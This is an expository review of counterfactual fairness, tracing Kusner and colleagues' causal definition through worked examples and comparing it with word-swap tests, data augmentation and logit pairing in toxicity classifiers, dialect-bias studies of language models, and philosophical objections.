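# Counterfactual fairness in text classification and industry practice: what was taken from Kusner and colleagues' causal definition

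## What counterfactual fairness means in a causal model

Under counterfactual fairness, a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different demographic group. Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva introduced this criterion in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), using a causal model to compute what the prediction would have been. Garg, Perot and colleagues soon applied the name to a simpler test on text. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018), they replaced words such as "gay" with words such as "straight" and measured how much a classifier's score changed. Whether the two tests are equivalent depends on the details of the 2017 definition.

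That definition addresses a problem with machine-learning systems, which learn from past records that often reflect past discrimination in insurance, lending, hiring and policing. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, a 2020 *Nature* comment by Loftus and Kusner, describes an algorithm used across the United States that took health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Less had been spent on Black patients because systemic racism had kept them from care, so the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Such an error can arise even if race is not an input.

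Several statistical fairness criteria already existed in 2017. Demographic parity requires the rate of positive predictions to be equal across groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds, also called equality of odds. A yes-or-no classifier satisfies it if its true positive rate (the share of actual positives it labels positive) and its true negative rate (the share of actual negatives it labels negative) are each equal across groups. A filter for abusive comments would meet this standard if it caught the same share of abusive comments and let through the same share of harmless ones, whichever group the comments mentioned.

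Checking a criterion such as equal true positive rates requires only each case's group, true outcome and prediction. That is convenient but also limiting. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed the criterion, proved that two situations with different causal structures can produce identical statistics, even though people might judge them quite differently. The "true outcome" may also be biased. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Police make more arrests where they patrol more heavily, and a person without an arrest has not necessarily obeyed the law. Equalizing true positive rates against such labels does not remove the unfairness in them. Kusner and colleagues argue that removing it requires modeling how the data came about.

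### Computing a counterfactual

Kusner and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's framework. A structural causal model has three parts, (U, V, F). V is the set of observed variables, such as a person's race, income and car. U is the set of background variables, unobserved factors that no variable in V causes. F is a set of equations, one for each observed variable, stating how its direct causes and some of the background variables produce it. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph, which Kusner and colleagues assume has no loops. A variable's descendants are all the variables reached by following the arrows from it. Given values for the variables in U, the equations determine the value of every variable in V.

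*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives a small worked example inspired by the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. A tax authority predicts fraud from income. Nationality N is 1 for locals and 0 for immigrants, and it affects income I, on a scale from 0 to 1, through I = 0.5 + 0.2N + U_I. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9. What would his income have been if he were an immigrant?

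Pearl's procedure has three steps. Abduction infers the background variables from what is known about the person. For Bob, U_I must be 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2. Action replaces the equation for the attribute with its other value, here N = 0. Prediction runs the remaining equations with the background variables unchanged, which gives an income of 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7. The classifier gave the real Bob a fraud probability of 0.2. To be fair to Bob, it must give a similarly low probability to an immigrant with an income of 0.7. Its output for an immigrant who earns 0.9 is irrelevant to this test.

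In most applications, the first step, abduction, does not yield a single value for U. Kusner and colleagues therefore treat U as uncertain and use the person's data to update a prior distribution over it. The counterfactual prediction is then also a distribution.

### The definition and its first consequence

Write A for the protected attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race or sex on which a decision should not depend. X stands for the person's other observed features, Y for the outcome of interest and Ŷ for the prediction. The paper's Definition 5 calls a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every x and a,

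P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take. The subscript A←a′ means that the action step has set A to a′. In words: take a person with features x and attribute a, and infer that person's background variables from those facts. The distribution of predictions must be the same whether A keeps its actual value or takes another one, with everything that A causes recomputed accordingly.

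Both sides of the equation condition on the same facts, X = x and A = a. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, explains that Kusner and colleagues chose this form to show that using A and X as evidence about the person is allowed and even central. The 2017 text also specifies that whatever does not causally depend on A stays constant. Looser wording can obscure these points. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey that Kusner and Silva wrote with three colleagues, paraphrases the criterion as a world in which only the protected attribute has changed, "everything else remaining equal", which a quick reader could take to mean that the other inputs stay the same.

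By the paper's Lemma 1, a predictor is counterfactually fair if it is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. This follows from the definition because changing A in the action step cannot alter a variable that A does not cause, directly or through other variables. Such variables therefore have the same distribution in both worlds, and so does any predictor computed only from them.

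In many problems, race and sex affect most or all of the observed variables. Kusner and colleagues' main method is therefore to estimate the background variables for each person in the training data and then fit a predictor to those estimates, together with any observed variables that A does not affect. The calculation can still use a descendant of A, as long as its dependence on A cancels out in the final prediction.

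Counterfactual fairness is far from the most obvious remedy, fairness through unawareness, which only deletes the protected attribute from the inputs. Hardt and colleagues had already dismissed unawareness because a system can often infer the missing attribute from other features. Kusner and colleagues go further and show that deleting the attribute can introduce unfairness where there was none, and Silva later called unawareness "a silly concept".

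### The red car

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. So race (A) and aggressiveness (U) both cause the preference for red cars (X), but only aggressiveness causes accidents (Y).

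The paper's supplement gives a linear version, X = αA + βU and Y = γU. With α = β = 1 and γ = 2, these become X = A + U and Y = 2U. (These values and the driver below are illustrative and not from the paper.) Suppose a driver has A = 1 and X = 3. Abduction gives U = 3 − 1 = 2. If A had been 0, X would have been 0 + 2 = 2. The accident risk, Y = 2U, is 4 whether A is 1 or 0.

An insurer that practises unawareness predicts from X alone. The simplest such predictor is X itself, and multiplying it by a constant, as a fitted regression would, does not affect the argument. This predictor gives the driver a 3, but would have given a 2 had the driver belonged to the other group. An insurer that regresses Y on both X and A obtains 2X − 2A, which equals 2U but uses only variables the insurer can observe. The prediction is 4 for both the actual driver (6 − 2) and the counterfactual one (4 − 0), so it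 is fair by the causal definition, but the insurer has to use race to compute it.

A simpler test, the attribute flip, needs no causal model. It changes the recorded attribute, keeps every other input the same, and checks whether the prediction changes. For the same driver, it sets A to 0 and keeps X at 3.

| Predictor | Actual driver (A = 1, X = 3) | Causal counterfactual (A = 0, X = 2) | Attribute flip (A = 0, X = 3) |
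|---|---|---|---|
| 2X − 2A | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| X | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The predictor 2X − 2A is counterfactually fair but fails the attribute flip, while the predictor X passes the flip but is not counterfactually fair. Any predictor that ignores A passes an attribute flip, however much of A's influence reaches it through other inputs, and a predictor that corrects for that influence will fail the flip because of the correction. The two tests are guaranteed to agree only if A causes none of the other inputs, because recomputing those inputs after changing A then leaves them unchanged.

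Adding the protected attribute to a regression does not always make its predictions counterfactually fair. In the policing example, neighbourhood depends on race and affects recorded arrests. If Y = 2U + X in the same illustrative model, the regression on X and A gives 3X − 2A, which falls from 7 to 6 when A changes and X changes with it. The prediction changes because A affects the outcome the regression is fitted to. A fair predictor would have to use U and leave out what A contributes to Y through X.

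### The same person, or two people who match

Kusner and colleagues warn that their criterion is "substantially different from comparing different individuals" who match on X. In the red-car example, suppose two drivers both have X = 3, but the first has A = 1 and U = 2, while the second has A = 0 and U = 3. The second driver is more aggressive, so the fair predictor rightly gives 4 for the first and 6 for the second, the same figures that the attribute flip produced. In this model, changing A from 1 to 0 while holding X at 3 amounts to replacing the driver with a more aggressive one. More generally, Silva notes that the same person would not usually have the same X under both values of A.

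The flip remains common enough that recent work still argues against it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, call it the naive counterfactual. In credit data, they note, residential segregation ties zip code to race, so changing race while keeping the zip code can describe an applicant one would rarely or never meet. They instead pair each applicant with a real applicant from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. This avoids implausible applicants, but it compares two different people, and they say they do not claim causal validity for it.

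### What the definition takes for granted

All of this requires a causal model, which the data alone cannot supply. The 2017 paper states that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations. Silva gives an example that applies to the red car. Suppose X has a separate noise term for each value of A, rather than one noise term shared by both worlds. No experiment could distinguish this model from X = A + U, but the driver's X under A = 0 would no longer be exactly 2, and the predictor 2X − 2A would no longer be guaranteed fair.

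In a 2023 paper, Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argued that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. Silva replied that the two coincide only under strong causal assumptions. Work that connects them now tends to state those assumptions. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), for example, derives a form of demographic parity that holds among people with the same value of a latent variable, for one specified causal model.

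Even the graph, which is less demanding to specify than the equations, is seldom certain. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10^18 loop-free graphs. Valério and colleagues used an algorithm to generate many plausible graphs for a synthetic dataset and computed counterfactuals under each. For a random forest classifier, the average variance of a person's counterfactual score across graphs was 0.0277 with no prior knowledge, and 0.0183 when they specified that the other features could not cause the protected attribute. An audit that reports one figure from one graph does not show this variation.

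"Counterfactual Fairness" demonstrates its definition on law-school records rather than text, using a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American schools to predict first-year grades. The paper assumes that race and sex affect entrance scores and earlier grades, so no observed feature was safe to use directly. One fair predictor used an inferred variable called knowledge, and the other used the part of each score that race and sex did not explain. These predictors were somewhat less accurate, with a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.929 and 0.918 respectively, compared with 0.873 when all features were used and 0.894 when race and sex were left out.

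Some critics doubt that race or sex can be a cause, since nobody can intervene on either. Kusner and colleagues reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for many narrower interventions, some of which people can carry out. For example, they read the experiment that randomises the names on job applications as an intervention on one aspect of race, how others perceive it.

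## Counterfactual token fairness and data augmentation in text classification

Garg and colleagues set out to repair a toxicity classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. Lucas Dixon and colleagues had already traced errors of this kind to the training data. Words such as "gay" occur relatively often in comments that human raters have labelled toxic, so a model can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. A forum that filtered comments with such a model would block harmless remarks about gay people.

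Garg was at Stanford and the other five authors were at Google. They cite Kusner and colleagues and similarly ask whether a comment's score would change if it "referenced" a different group. The attribute therefore belongs to whoever the comment mentions, and the writer's own identity plays no part. This is a large departure from the car-insurance example, where the attribute belonged to the driver the insurer was judging.

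### Fairness as agreement between swapped texts

Write f(x) for the score that a classifier gives to a text x, and Φ(x) for the set of counterfactual versions of x. The classifier is counterfactually fair, in Garg and colleagues' first definition, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x),

where ε is a tolerance chosen in advance. Everything depends on how one builds Φ. For their second definition, counterfactual token fairness (CTF), they start from a list of identity terms, meaning words that name a demographic group. For each pair of terms on the list, they replace every occurrence of one with the other, and Φ(x) collects the results. A text that contains none of the listed terms has no counterfactuals, so every classifier passes the test on it. Unlike Kusner and colleagues' Definition 5, this one requires no inference about background variables, and the remaining words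 stay as they were. Garg and colleagues themselves describe it as "more limited than general counterfactual fairness".

To measure how far a classifier falls short, they use the CTF gap, which averages |f(x) − f(x′)| over all swaps of a text and then over all texts that have swaps. Suppose the list held only "gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim". The original classifier gave "Some people are Jewish" 0.28 and "Some people are Muslim" 0.46. The gap for "Some people are straight" would then be (0.96 + 0.26 + 0.44) / 3, or about 0.55.

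### Three remedies

Blindness replaces every listed term with one shared placeholder, IDENTITY. The placeholder shows that a comment mentions a group but not which one, so the gap on listed terms is zero by construction. The method resembles fairness through unawareness and shares its weakness, since other words can reveal the group. Garg and colleagues give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", in which the place of worship changes along with the identity term.

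Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments to the training data, each with the same label as its original. Other researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

Counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) changes the training objective instead. A logit is the raw number g(x) that a classifier computes before squeezing it into a score between 0 and 1. CLP minimises

Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E |g(x) − g(x′)|,

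where both sums run over the training texts. J is the ordinary loss for predicting f(x) when the label is y, and E is the average over counterfactuals x′ drawn at random from Φ(x). To save computation, Garg and colleagues draw just one per text each time. They adapted the penalty from a technique for defending classifiers against inputs that an attacker has altered to fool them.

The constant λ sets how much agreement between the two texts matters relative to accuracy. If the texts score 0.98 and 0.02, their logits are about 3.9 and −3.9, a difference of 7.8. The ordinary loss for scoring a harmless sentence at 0.98 is about 3.9. With λ = 0.05, the penalty adds only 0.4 to that loss, but with λ = 5 it adds 39. The penalty does not depend on the label y, so it is zero whenever the two texts get the same logit, even if both predictions are wrong.

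### The experiment

Garg and colleagues trained convolutional neural networks, which detect short patterns of words, on a public set of 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They took 50 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues, used 35 in training and held back the other 15 to test whether any improvement carried over to new terms. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results. For the fairness tests, they used a private set of comments from another forum, where identity terms were more common. They computed CTF gaps only on comments of at most ten tokens (roughly, words), because swapping identity terms is more likely to make sense in short texts.

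The table gives the CTF gaps on non-toxic comments. The last two columns measure departures from equalized odds as average differences between identity terms in the share of toxic comments caught and the share of non-toxic comments let through.

| Method | CTF gap, training terms | CTF gap, held-out terms | True-positive-rate gap | True-negative-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.082 | 0.084 |
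| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.114 | 0.039 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.065 |
| CLP, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 0.058 |
| CLP, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.104 | 0.039 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.112 | 0.041 |

On the training terms, counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) at λ = 5 almost closed the counterfactual token fairness gap, while augmentation barely narrowed it. On a separate set of artificial non-toxic sentences, augmentation widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. Neither method helped much on held-out terms, where the gap fell at best from 0.091 to 0.076. Anyone using these methods would therefore need to list nearly every term that matters in advance.

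Overall accuracy hardly differed between methods. Garg and colleagues measured it by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and every method scored between 0.962 and 0.964. But they computed AUC on Wikipedia comments, where identity terms are rarer. Among comments that contained an identity term used in training, the methods that narrowed the CTF gap let more harmless comments through but missed more toxic ones.

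The scores for "Some people are …", completed with four different terms, show how differently the three methods work:

| Method | "gay" | "straight" | "Muslim" | "Christian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blindness | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Augmentation | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| CLP, λ = 5 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

At the 0.5 cut-off that Garg and colleagues used to count errors, the blind model gives both sentences of the original pair the same wrong label, toxic. The augmented model still classifies "Some people are gay" as toxic, and only CLP gives both sentences a low score. "Christian" was a held-out term, so it stayed in the blind model's input. As a result, blindness slightly widened the score difference between the Muslim and Christian sentences, from 0.42 to 0.45.

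### Pairs that should get different scores

Swapping one identity term for another should sometimes change a classifier's score, but CTF doesn't allow for this. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, while "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that forcing equal scores on them can harm the more vulnerable group, because the classifier may stop catching abuse aimed at that group.

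Garg and colleagues expected asymmetric pairs, in which swapping the identity term should change the label, to be rarer among non-toxic comments. A harmless comment usually stays harmless whichever group it names, while most swaps will make a comment harmless if it is toxic only because it attacks one group. There are exceptions, such as a harmless comment in which "black power" becomes "white power". Because of this expected difference, they reported counterfactual token fairness gaps separately for toxic and non-toxic comments. They also trained a version of counterfactual logit pairing (CLP) that applied the penalty only to non-toxic comments.

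That version did not keep the distinction. At λ = 1, its CTF gap on toxic comments was 0.029, against 0.241 for the baseline, so it was equating asymmetric pairs without having been trained to. The cause was in the word embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. In the baseline, the embeddings of identity terms had an average similarity of 0.25, where 1 means they point in the same direction. At λ = 5, the average was 0.81 for the restricted version and 0.87 for ordinary CLP. A network that represents "gay" and "straight" almost identically can hardly distinguish them in any comment, toxic or not.

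Compared with the baseline, the classifier trained at λ = 5 newly missed 83 toxic comments that contained identity terms and newly caught only 20. The true-positive-rate gap between identity terms rose from 0.082 to 0.112. One author judged that 27 of the 83 missed comments had an asymmetric counterfactual and that none of the 20 did. Garg and colleagues conclude that asymmetry accounts for "a large chunk" of the loss, but it leaves 56 comments, about two-thirds, unexplained. Perhaps the model had also become less likely to classify any comment with an identity term as toxic.

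Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues at Carleton College repeated the study in *Replication of "Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness"*, using the public Civil Comments collection because they had no access to the original private comments. They confirmed the general trends, but CLP did worse than in the original and augmentation did better. On artificial non-toxic sentences, CLP at λ = 5 left a gap of 0.041, compared with 0.004 in the original. On real non-toxic comments, augmentation cut the gap from 0.064 to 0.024.

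The Carleton team also saw a much steeper fall in the share of toxic comments caught. They report that CLP with a high λ reached its near-zero gap "trivially by predicting most examples as non-toxic". The CTF gap cannot detect this failure, because a classifier that gives every comment the same score has a gap of zero. Their data came from a different source than their training comments, which may have made the problem worse, but a CTF gap means little without error rates.

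Augmentation's better result may be partly due to the number of swapped copies added. Garg and colleagues did not specify how many swapped versions of each comment they added. Zeng and colleagues added all of them, up to 34 per identity term. When they added only one random version, the gap on real comments fell only to 0.056.

### Where data augmentation came from

CDA has a separate history, which began with work on gender bias. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a literature review, describes an early form from 2018 in which researchers swapped gendered words and replaced names with neutral codes, so "Mary likes her mother Jan" became "E1 likes his father E2".

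Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, named the method counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). Given a dataset D of inputs x with correct outputs y, and an intervention c that swaps gendered words, they train on D together with every pair (c(x), y), so the correct output stays the same when the text changes. One of their tasks was coreference resolution, working out which words refer to the same person. In "The doctor ran because he is late", a model should link "doctor" to "he" as strongly as it would link "doctor" to "she". CDA reduced the average difference across occupations by 66% in one such model, and its accuracy score (F1) went from 67.2 to 67.4. In a small language model, simple swapping reduced the bias by 85%, but this somewhat overstates the benefit because Lu and colleagues measured bias with the same kind of swap that they had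 trained on.

Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied gender swapping to a problem much closer to that of Garg and colleagues. A model trained on a collection of sexist tweets had classified "You are a good woman" as sexist. Park and colleagues built 576 pairs of test sentences that differed only in gender, then added up how far the error rates for male and female sentences differed from the overall rate. For one type of network, gender swapping reduced this total from 0.254 to 0.040 for false positives and from 0.301 to 0.044 for false negatives, while AUC on the original test data fell from 0.887 to 0.879. A convolutional network improved less; its false-positive total fell from 0.263 to 0.104.

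CDA seems to have arisen independently of Kusner and colleagues. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Park and colleagues, both writing in 2018, cite the 2017 paper. Lu and colleagues use the terms "interventions" and "causal testing" for comparing a model's outputs on matched pairs that differ in one respect, but they specify no causal graph or structural equations. They describe the gender-swapping method of Jieyu Zhao and colleagues as an independent discovery. Garg and colleagues brought the two lines of work together, citing both Kusner and colleagues' criterion and Park and colleagues' swaps.

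### Names, grammar and the limits of a word list

Later work on CDA built on Lu and colleagues, again without citing the 2017 paper. Much of it dealt with sentences where a simple swap goes wrong. Lu and colleagues had not swapped words such as "queen" and "she" when these referred to a named person, so that Queen Elizabeth would not become a king. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, pointed out that this exception can duplicate a stereotype in the training data. If a text calls Tom a successful executive and then refers to him as "he", the copy keeps the "he".

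They solved this by swapping names too. They paired the 2,500 most common American names of each gender, matching them by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates gender. They also proposed counterfactual data substitution, which applies the swaps to each document with a probability of one half instead of adding a swapped copy, because duplication gives a text unnatural word counts. After training on the altered texts, words with a gender bias clustered much less by gender, with cluster purity down by 49% on average. Much of the association survived, since a classifier could still recover the former gender bias of 88.9% of such words in one of the two collections.

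They acknowledged that a list of gendered word pairs leaves out non-binary people, and that a pair such as "manager" and "manageress" reinforces a male reading of "manager", which has become neutral.

Languages with grammatical gender raise a further difficulty. To make the German engineer female in the Spanish sentence "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto", one must change four words, giving "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta". Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, built a system that changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must agree with it and rewrites them. It reduced stereotyping in language models by an average factor of 2.5 across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Simple swapping could damage a model's grammar.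 For the Spanish phrases meaning "the good engineer", a model's preference for correct over incorrect forms, measured as a log ratio, fell from 3.25 to 0.25 after simple swapping but rose to 4.05 with the new method.

### Edits that change the label

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes a feature that should not affect the output and keeps the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used a nearly opposite procedure with a similar name in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that the correct label changed from negative to positive, or the reverse, with no unnecessary changes. A classifier trained on these edits could learn to ignore features that should not affect the label, such as the film's genre.

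One of Kaushik and colleagues' classifiers got 79.3% of original reviews right but only 55.7% of the edited ones. After it was trained on both kinds, those figures rose to 81.7% and 92.0%. The researchers say they drew on causal thinking but do not use its "mathematical machinery".

Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2021), a Google team that included two of Garg's co-authors, brought the two procedures together in *Can We Improve Model Robustness through Secondary Attribute Counterfactuals?*. They observed that swapping identity terms balances those terms but not everything correlated with them. Human raters had labelled "Seeking transgender rights is extreme", which attacks a group, as toxic, and "Transgender rights activists are labeled extremists", which describes hostility towards the group, as non-toxic. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from the Google unit Jigsaw, classified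 both as toxic. The mix of attacks and descriptions differs from group to group, so a model trained only on identity swaps may still make more errors on some groups, or may become less able to distinguish attacks from descriptions.

Balashankar and colleagues generated sentences that varied both the group and the intent. They penalised differences in logits when only the group changed, rewarded differences when a change of intent changed the label, and gave extra weight to combinations that the original model had got wrong. Their model's AUC for individual identity groups was 2% to 7% higher than that of an ordinary fine-tuned model. However, it did worse on attacks against women, LGBT people and disabled people than a model that combined counterfactual data augmentation and logit pairing.

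### How well augmentation works now

Recent results still show a trade-off between false alarms and missed abuse. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, compiled 85 Dutch terms for social groups and generated swapped posts in four ways, two of them with large language models. Dictionary-based swaps raised overall accuracy from 0.75 to 0.79. The model recognised a larger share of acceptable posts (0.84, up from 0.72) but a smaller share of offensive ones (0.80, down from 0.91). Garg and colleagues had also found fewer false alarms and more missed abuse.

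Bauer and colleagues attribute their fairness criterion to Kusner and colleagues but define it as Pr(Ŷ | A = a₁) = Pr(Ŷ | A = a₂), which is demographic parity and involves no counterfactual.

The usual complaint about CDA in language models is that it reduces fluency along with bias. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, attribute the loss of fluency to swapped sentences that differ too much from a model's original training text. They had a larger model rewrite the swapped sentences with more context, then discarded those for which the smaller model's uncertainty was highest. In their tests on five small models, from BERT to Llama-3.2-1B, this reduced gender bias without the usual loss of language ability.

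## How much of the causal definition a word swap keeps

Garg and colleagues say their metric "implicitly defines a simple causal model for text generation", but they do not write the model down. Writing it down shows when a word swap gives the same answer as Kusner and colleagues' 2017 procedure. The reconstruction below appears in neither paper.

### The model behind the swap

Take texts that contain one listed identity term, possibly repeated. Let A be that term, C the remaining words with a gap wherever the term stood, and T the operation that fills the gaps. The text is then

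X = T(C, A).

Background variables determine C and A, and A does not cause C. The two may still be correlated, since whatever leads someone to write about a group may also affect their tone.

Now apply Pearl's three steps to "Some people are gay". Abduction is trivial because the text itself reveals both parts: C is "Some people are …" and A is "gay". Action sets A to "straight". Prediction refills the gap and gives "Some people are straight", which is exactly the text that Garg and colleagues produce by substitution. A classifier's score is a fixed function f of the text, so the distributions in Definition 5 shrink to single values and the definition becomes

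f(T(c, a)) = f(T(c, a′)) for every c, a and a′.

This is counterfactual token fairness (CTF) with a tolerance of zero, though the match is less exact for texts with several listed terms, because CTF only exchanges terms in pairs. A blind classifier is also fair here by Lemma 1, because it uses only C, which is not a descendant of A.

A word swap can therefore be a real counterfactual in Pearl's sense, but only in a model that requires almost no causal inference. The model assumes that A causes none of the other words, so, unlike in the example of Bob's income, no variables are hidden and nothing else changes when A is changed.

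The model fits real text only if the attribute of interest is a word in the text and the other words do not depend on it. Calling a difference in scores unfair also assumes that both texts deserve the same output.

### A word in the text or a trait of the writer

Since CTF skips texts without identity terms, a classifier could treat people differently because of how they write and still pass.

Language models do treat people differently based on their dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which people judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. They gave 12 models texts in African American English or standard American English, using prompts that never mentioned race, and measured how likely each model was to continue a prompt such as "a person who says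 … tends to be" with adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent". One set of texts paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with their translations into standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" with "I am so happy when I wake up".

The adjectives that the models linked most strongly to African American English were more negative than the ones Americans chose to describe African Americans in any of a series of studies that began in 1933. Hofmann and colleagues also set up imaginary trials in which the only evidence was something the defendant had said or written. The models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

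A test that named the group would have missed this. When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Training on human feedback seems to have widened the gap between the stereotypes models state openly and those triggered by dialect. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the openly stated stereotypes rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while those triggered by dialect stayed near −1.

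Newer models show the same kind of bias. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences, each written in four varieties of English and attributed to a prospective tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than standard American English in tenant screening, but worse as the relationship became closer. The two Nigerian varieties share a national and racial identity, so Abdullah and Orji conclude that the models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to race. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them.

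Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the 2,019 tweet pairs on 12 traits. The bias grew when a model rated both tweets in one prompt, as it might rate competing job candidates, though the increase was less consistent across variants of LLaMA. They then fine-tuned models to give both tweets in a pair the score that the standard English version had received, a method they call counterfactual fairness fine-tuning. This reduced the bias on some traits, such as sophistication, when the model rated tweets separately, but not consistently when it rated them side by side.

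Dialect pairs come closer to the 2017 definition than identity terms do, because the attribute belongs to the writer and many words change together. But both texts in a pair have the same meaning, even though dialect and topic are correlated. Hofmann and colleagues therefore also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects. This lets topics differ, but the tweets come from different writers, and Kusner and colleagues had warned against treating such a comparison as a counterfactual. Neither design shows what the same person would have written if their race had been different.

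### Words that change together

Even when the sensitive attribute is a word in the text, other words can depend on it, as the place of worship depends on the religion in Garg and colleagues' example. The causal counterfactual of "Christians go to church" is "Jews go to temple", but swapping only the word for the religious group gives "Jews go to church".

A classifier that ignores "Christians" and "Jews" but scores "temple" as more toxic than "church" would pass the swap test and fail the causal one, like the insurer that ignored race but charged more for red cars. The swap test can also make the opposite mistake. A classifier might give "Jews go to church" an unusual score only because the sentence is odd, and the test would count this as unfairness towards Jews.

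### Whether both texts deserve the same output

Asymmetric counterfactuals such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" raise a different problem, because the causal definition does not exempt them. Kusner and colleagues take the choice of protected attributes as given, and they intend their criterion to apply even when the true outcome depends on the attribute. They argue that if race affects whether people default on loans, people are being punished for something outside their control, and a fair prediction should not punish them for it too.

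That argument does not apply to "That's so gay". The identity term changes the correct label because it changes what the sentence means, and scoring the two sentences equally would not correct any injustice. Garg and colleagues therefore relax the 2017 criterion when they recommend leaving out asymmetric pairs. Both papers mention path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness, which allow an attribute to influence a prediction along some causal paths but not others. Someone must still decide which paths are acceptable, and Garg and colleagues say the answer varies with the task and the cultural sensitivities of the people who use the results.

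### The objection that race cannot be changed on its own

Some critics reject the counterfactual itself. In a 2019 law review article, Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that the counterfactual causal model is the wrong way to detect racial discrimination. If race is a social construct, it may make no sense to imagine changing someone's race and everything associated with it while they remain the same person.

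Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, develop the objection by asking which theory of race would allow the change. Sceptics deny that races exist, so on their view there is nothing to change. Social constructivists tie race to history and hierarchies of power, which one cannot change for a single person. The remaining view is that race is a set of biological traits, which Kasirzadeh and Smart regard as scientifically outdated and potentially harmful. They also reject Kusner and colleagues' suggestion that one can intervene on how others perceive a person's race, because people do not agree on what they are perceiving.

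Part of this criticism applies better to the attribute flip than to the 2017 definition. Kasirzadeh and Smart say counterfactual fairness assumes that everything else about the individual stays the same, whereas Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what the attribute does not cause. But Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask how we can know what race does not cause, and anyone building a causal model can only assume the answer.

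Garg and colleagues reply that they manipulate "identity tokens in text, rather than the actual identities of individuals". This answers the objection, since anyone can replace one word with another. But it means that a swap test gives evidence only about how a classifier treats the word "Muslim", not about how it treats Muslim writers. A well-defined edit can also produce the wrong comparison, as "Jews go to church" shows.

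### What statistics can and cannot establish

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, asked what one can check without counterfactual texts. They call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a feature Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the text that would have existed had Z been z. They say this is the same as counterfactual fairness when Z is a protected attribute, citing both Kusner and colleagues and Garg and colleagues. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, showed that this definition is equivalent to Kusner and colleagues' 2017 definition. CTF is equivalent to them only in a model such as X = T(C, A).

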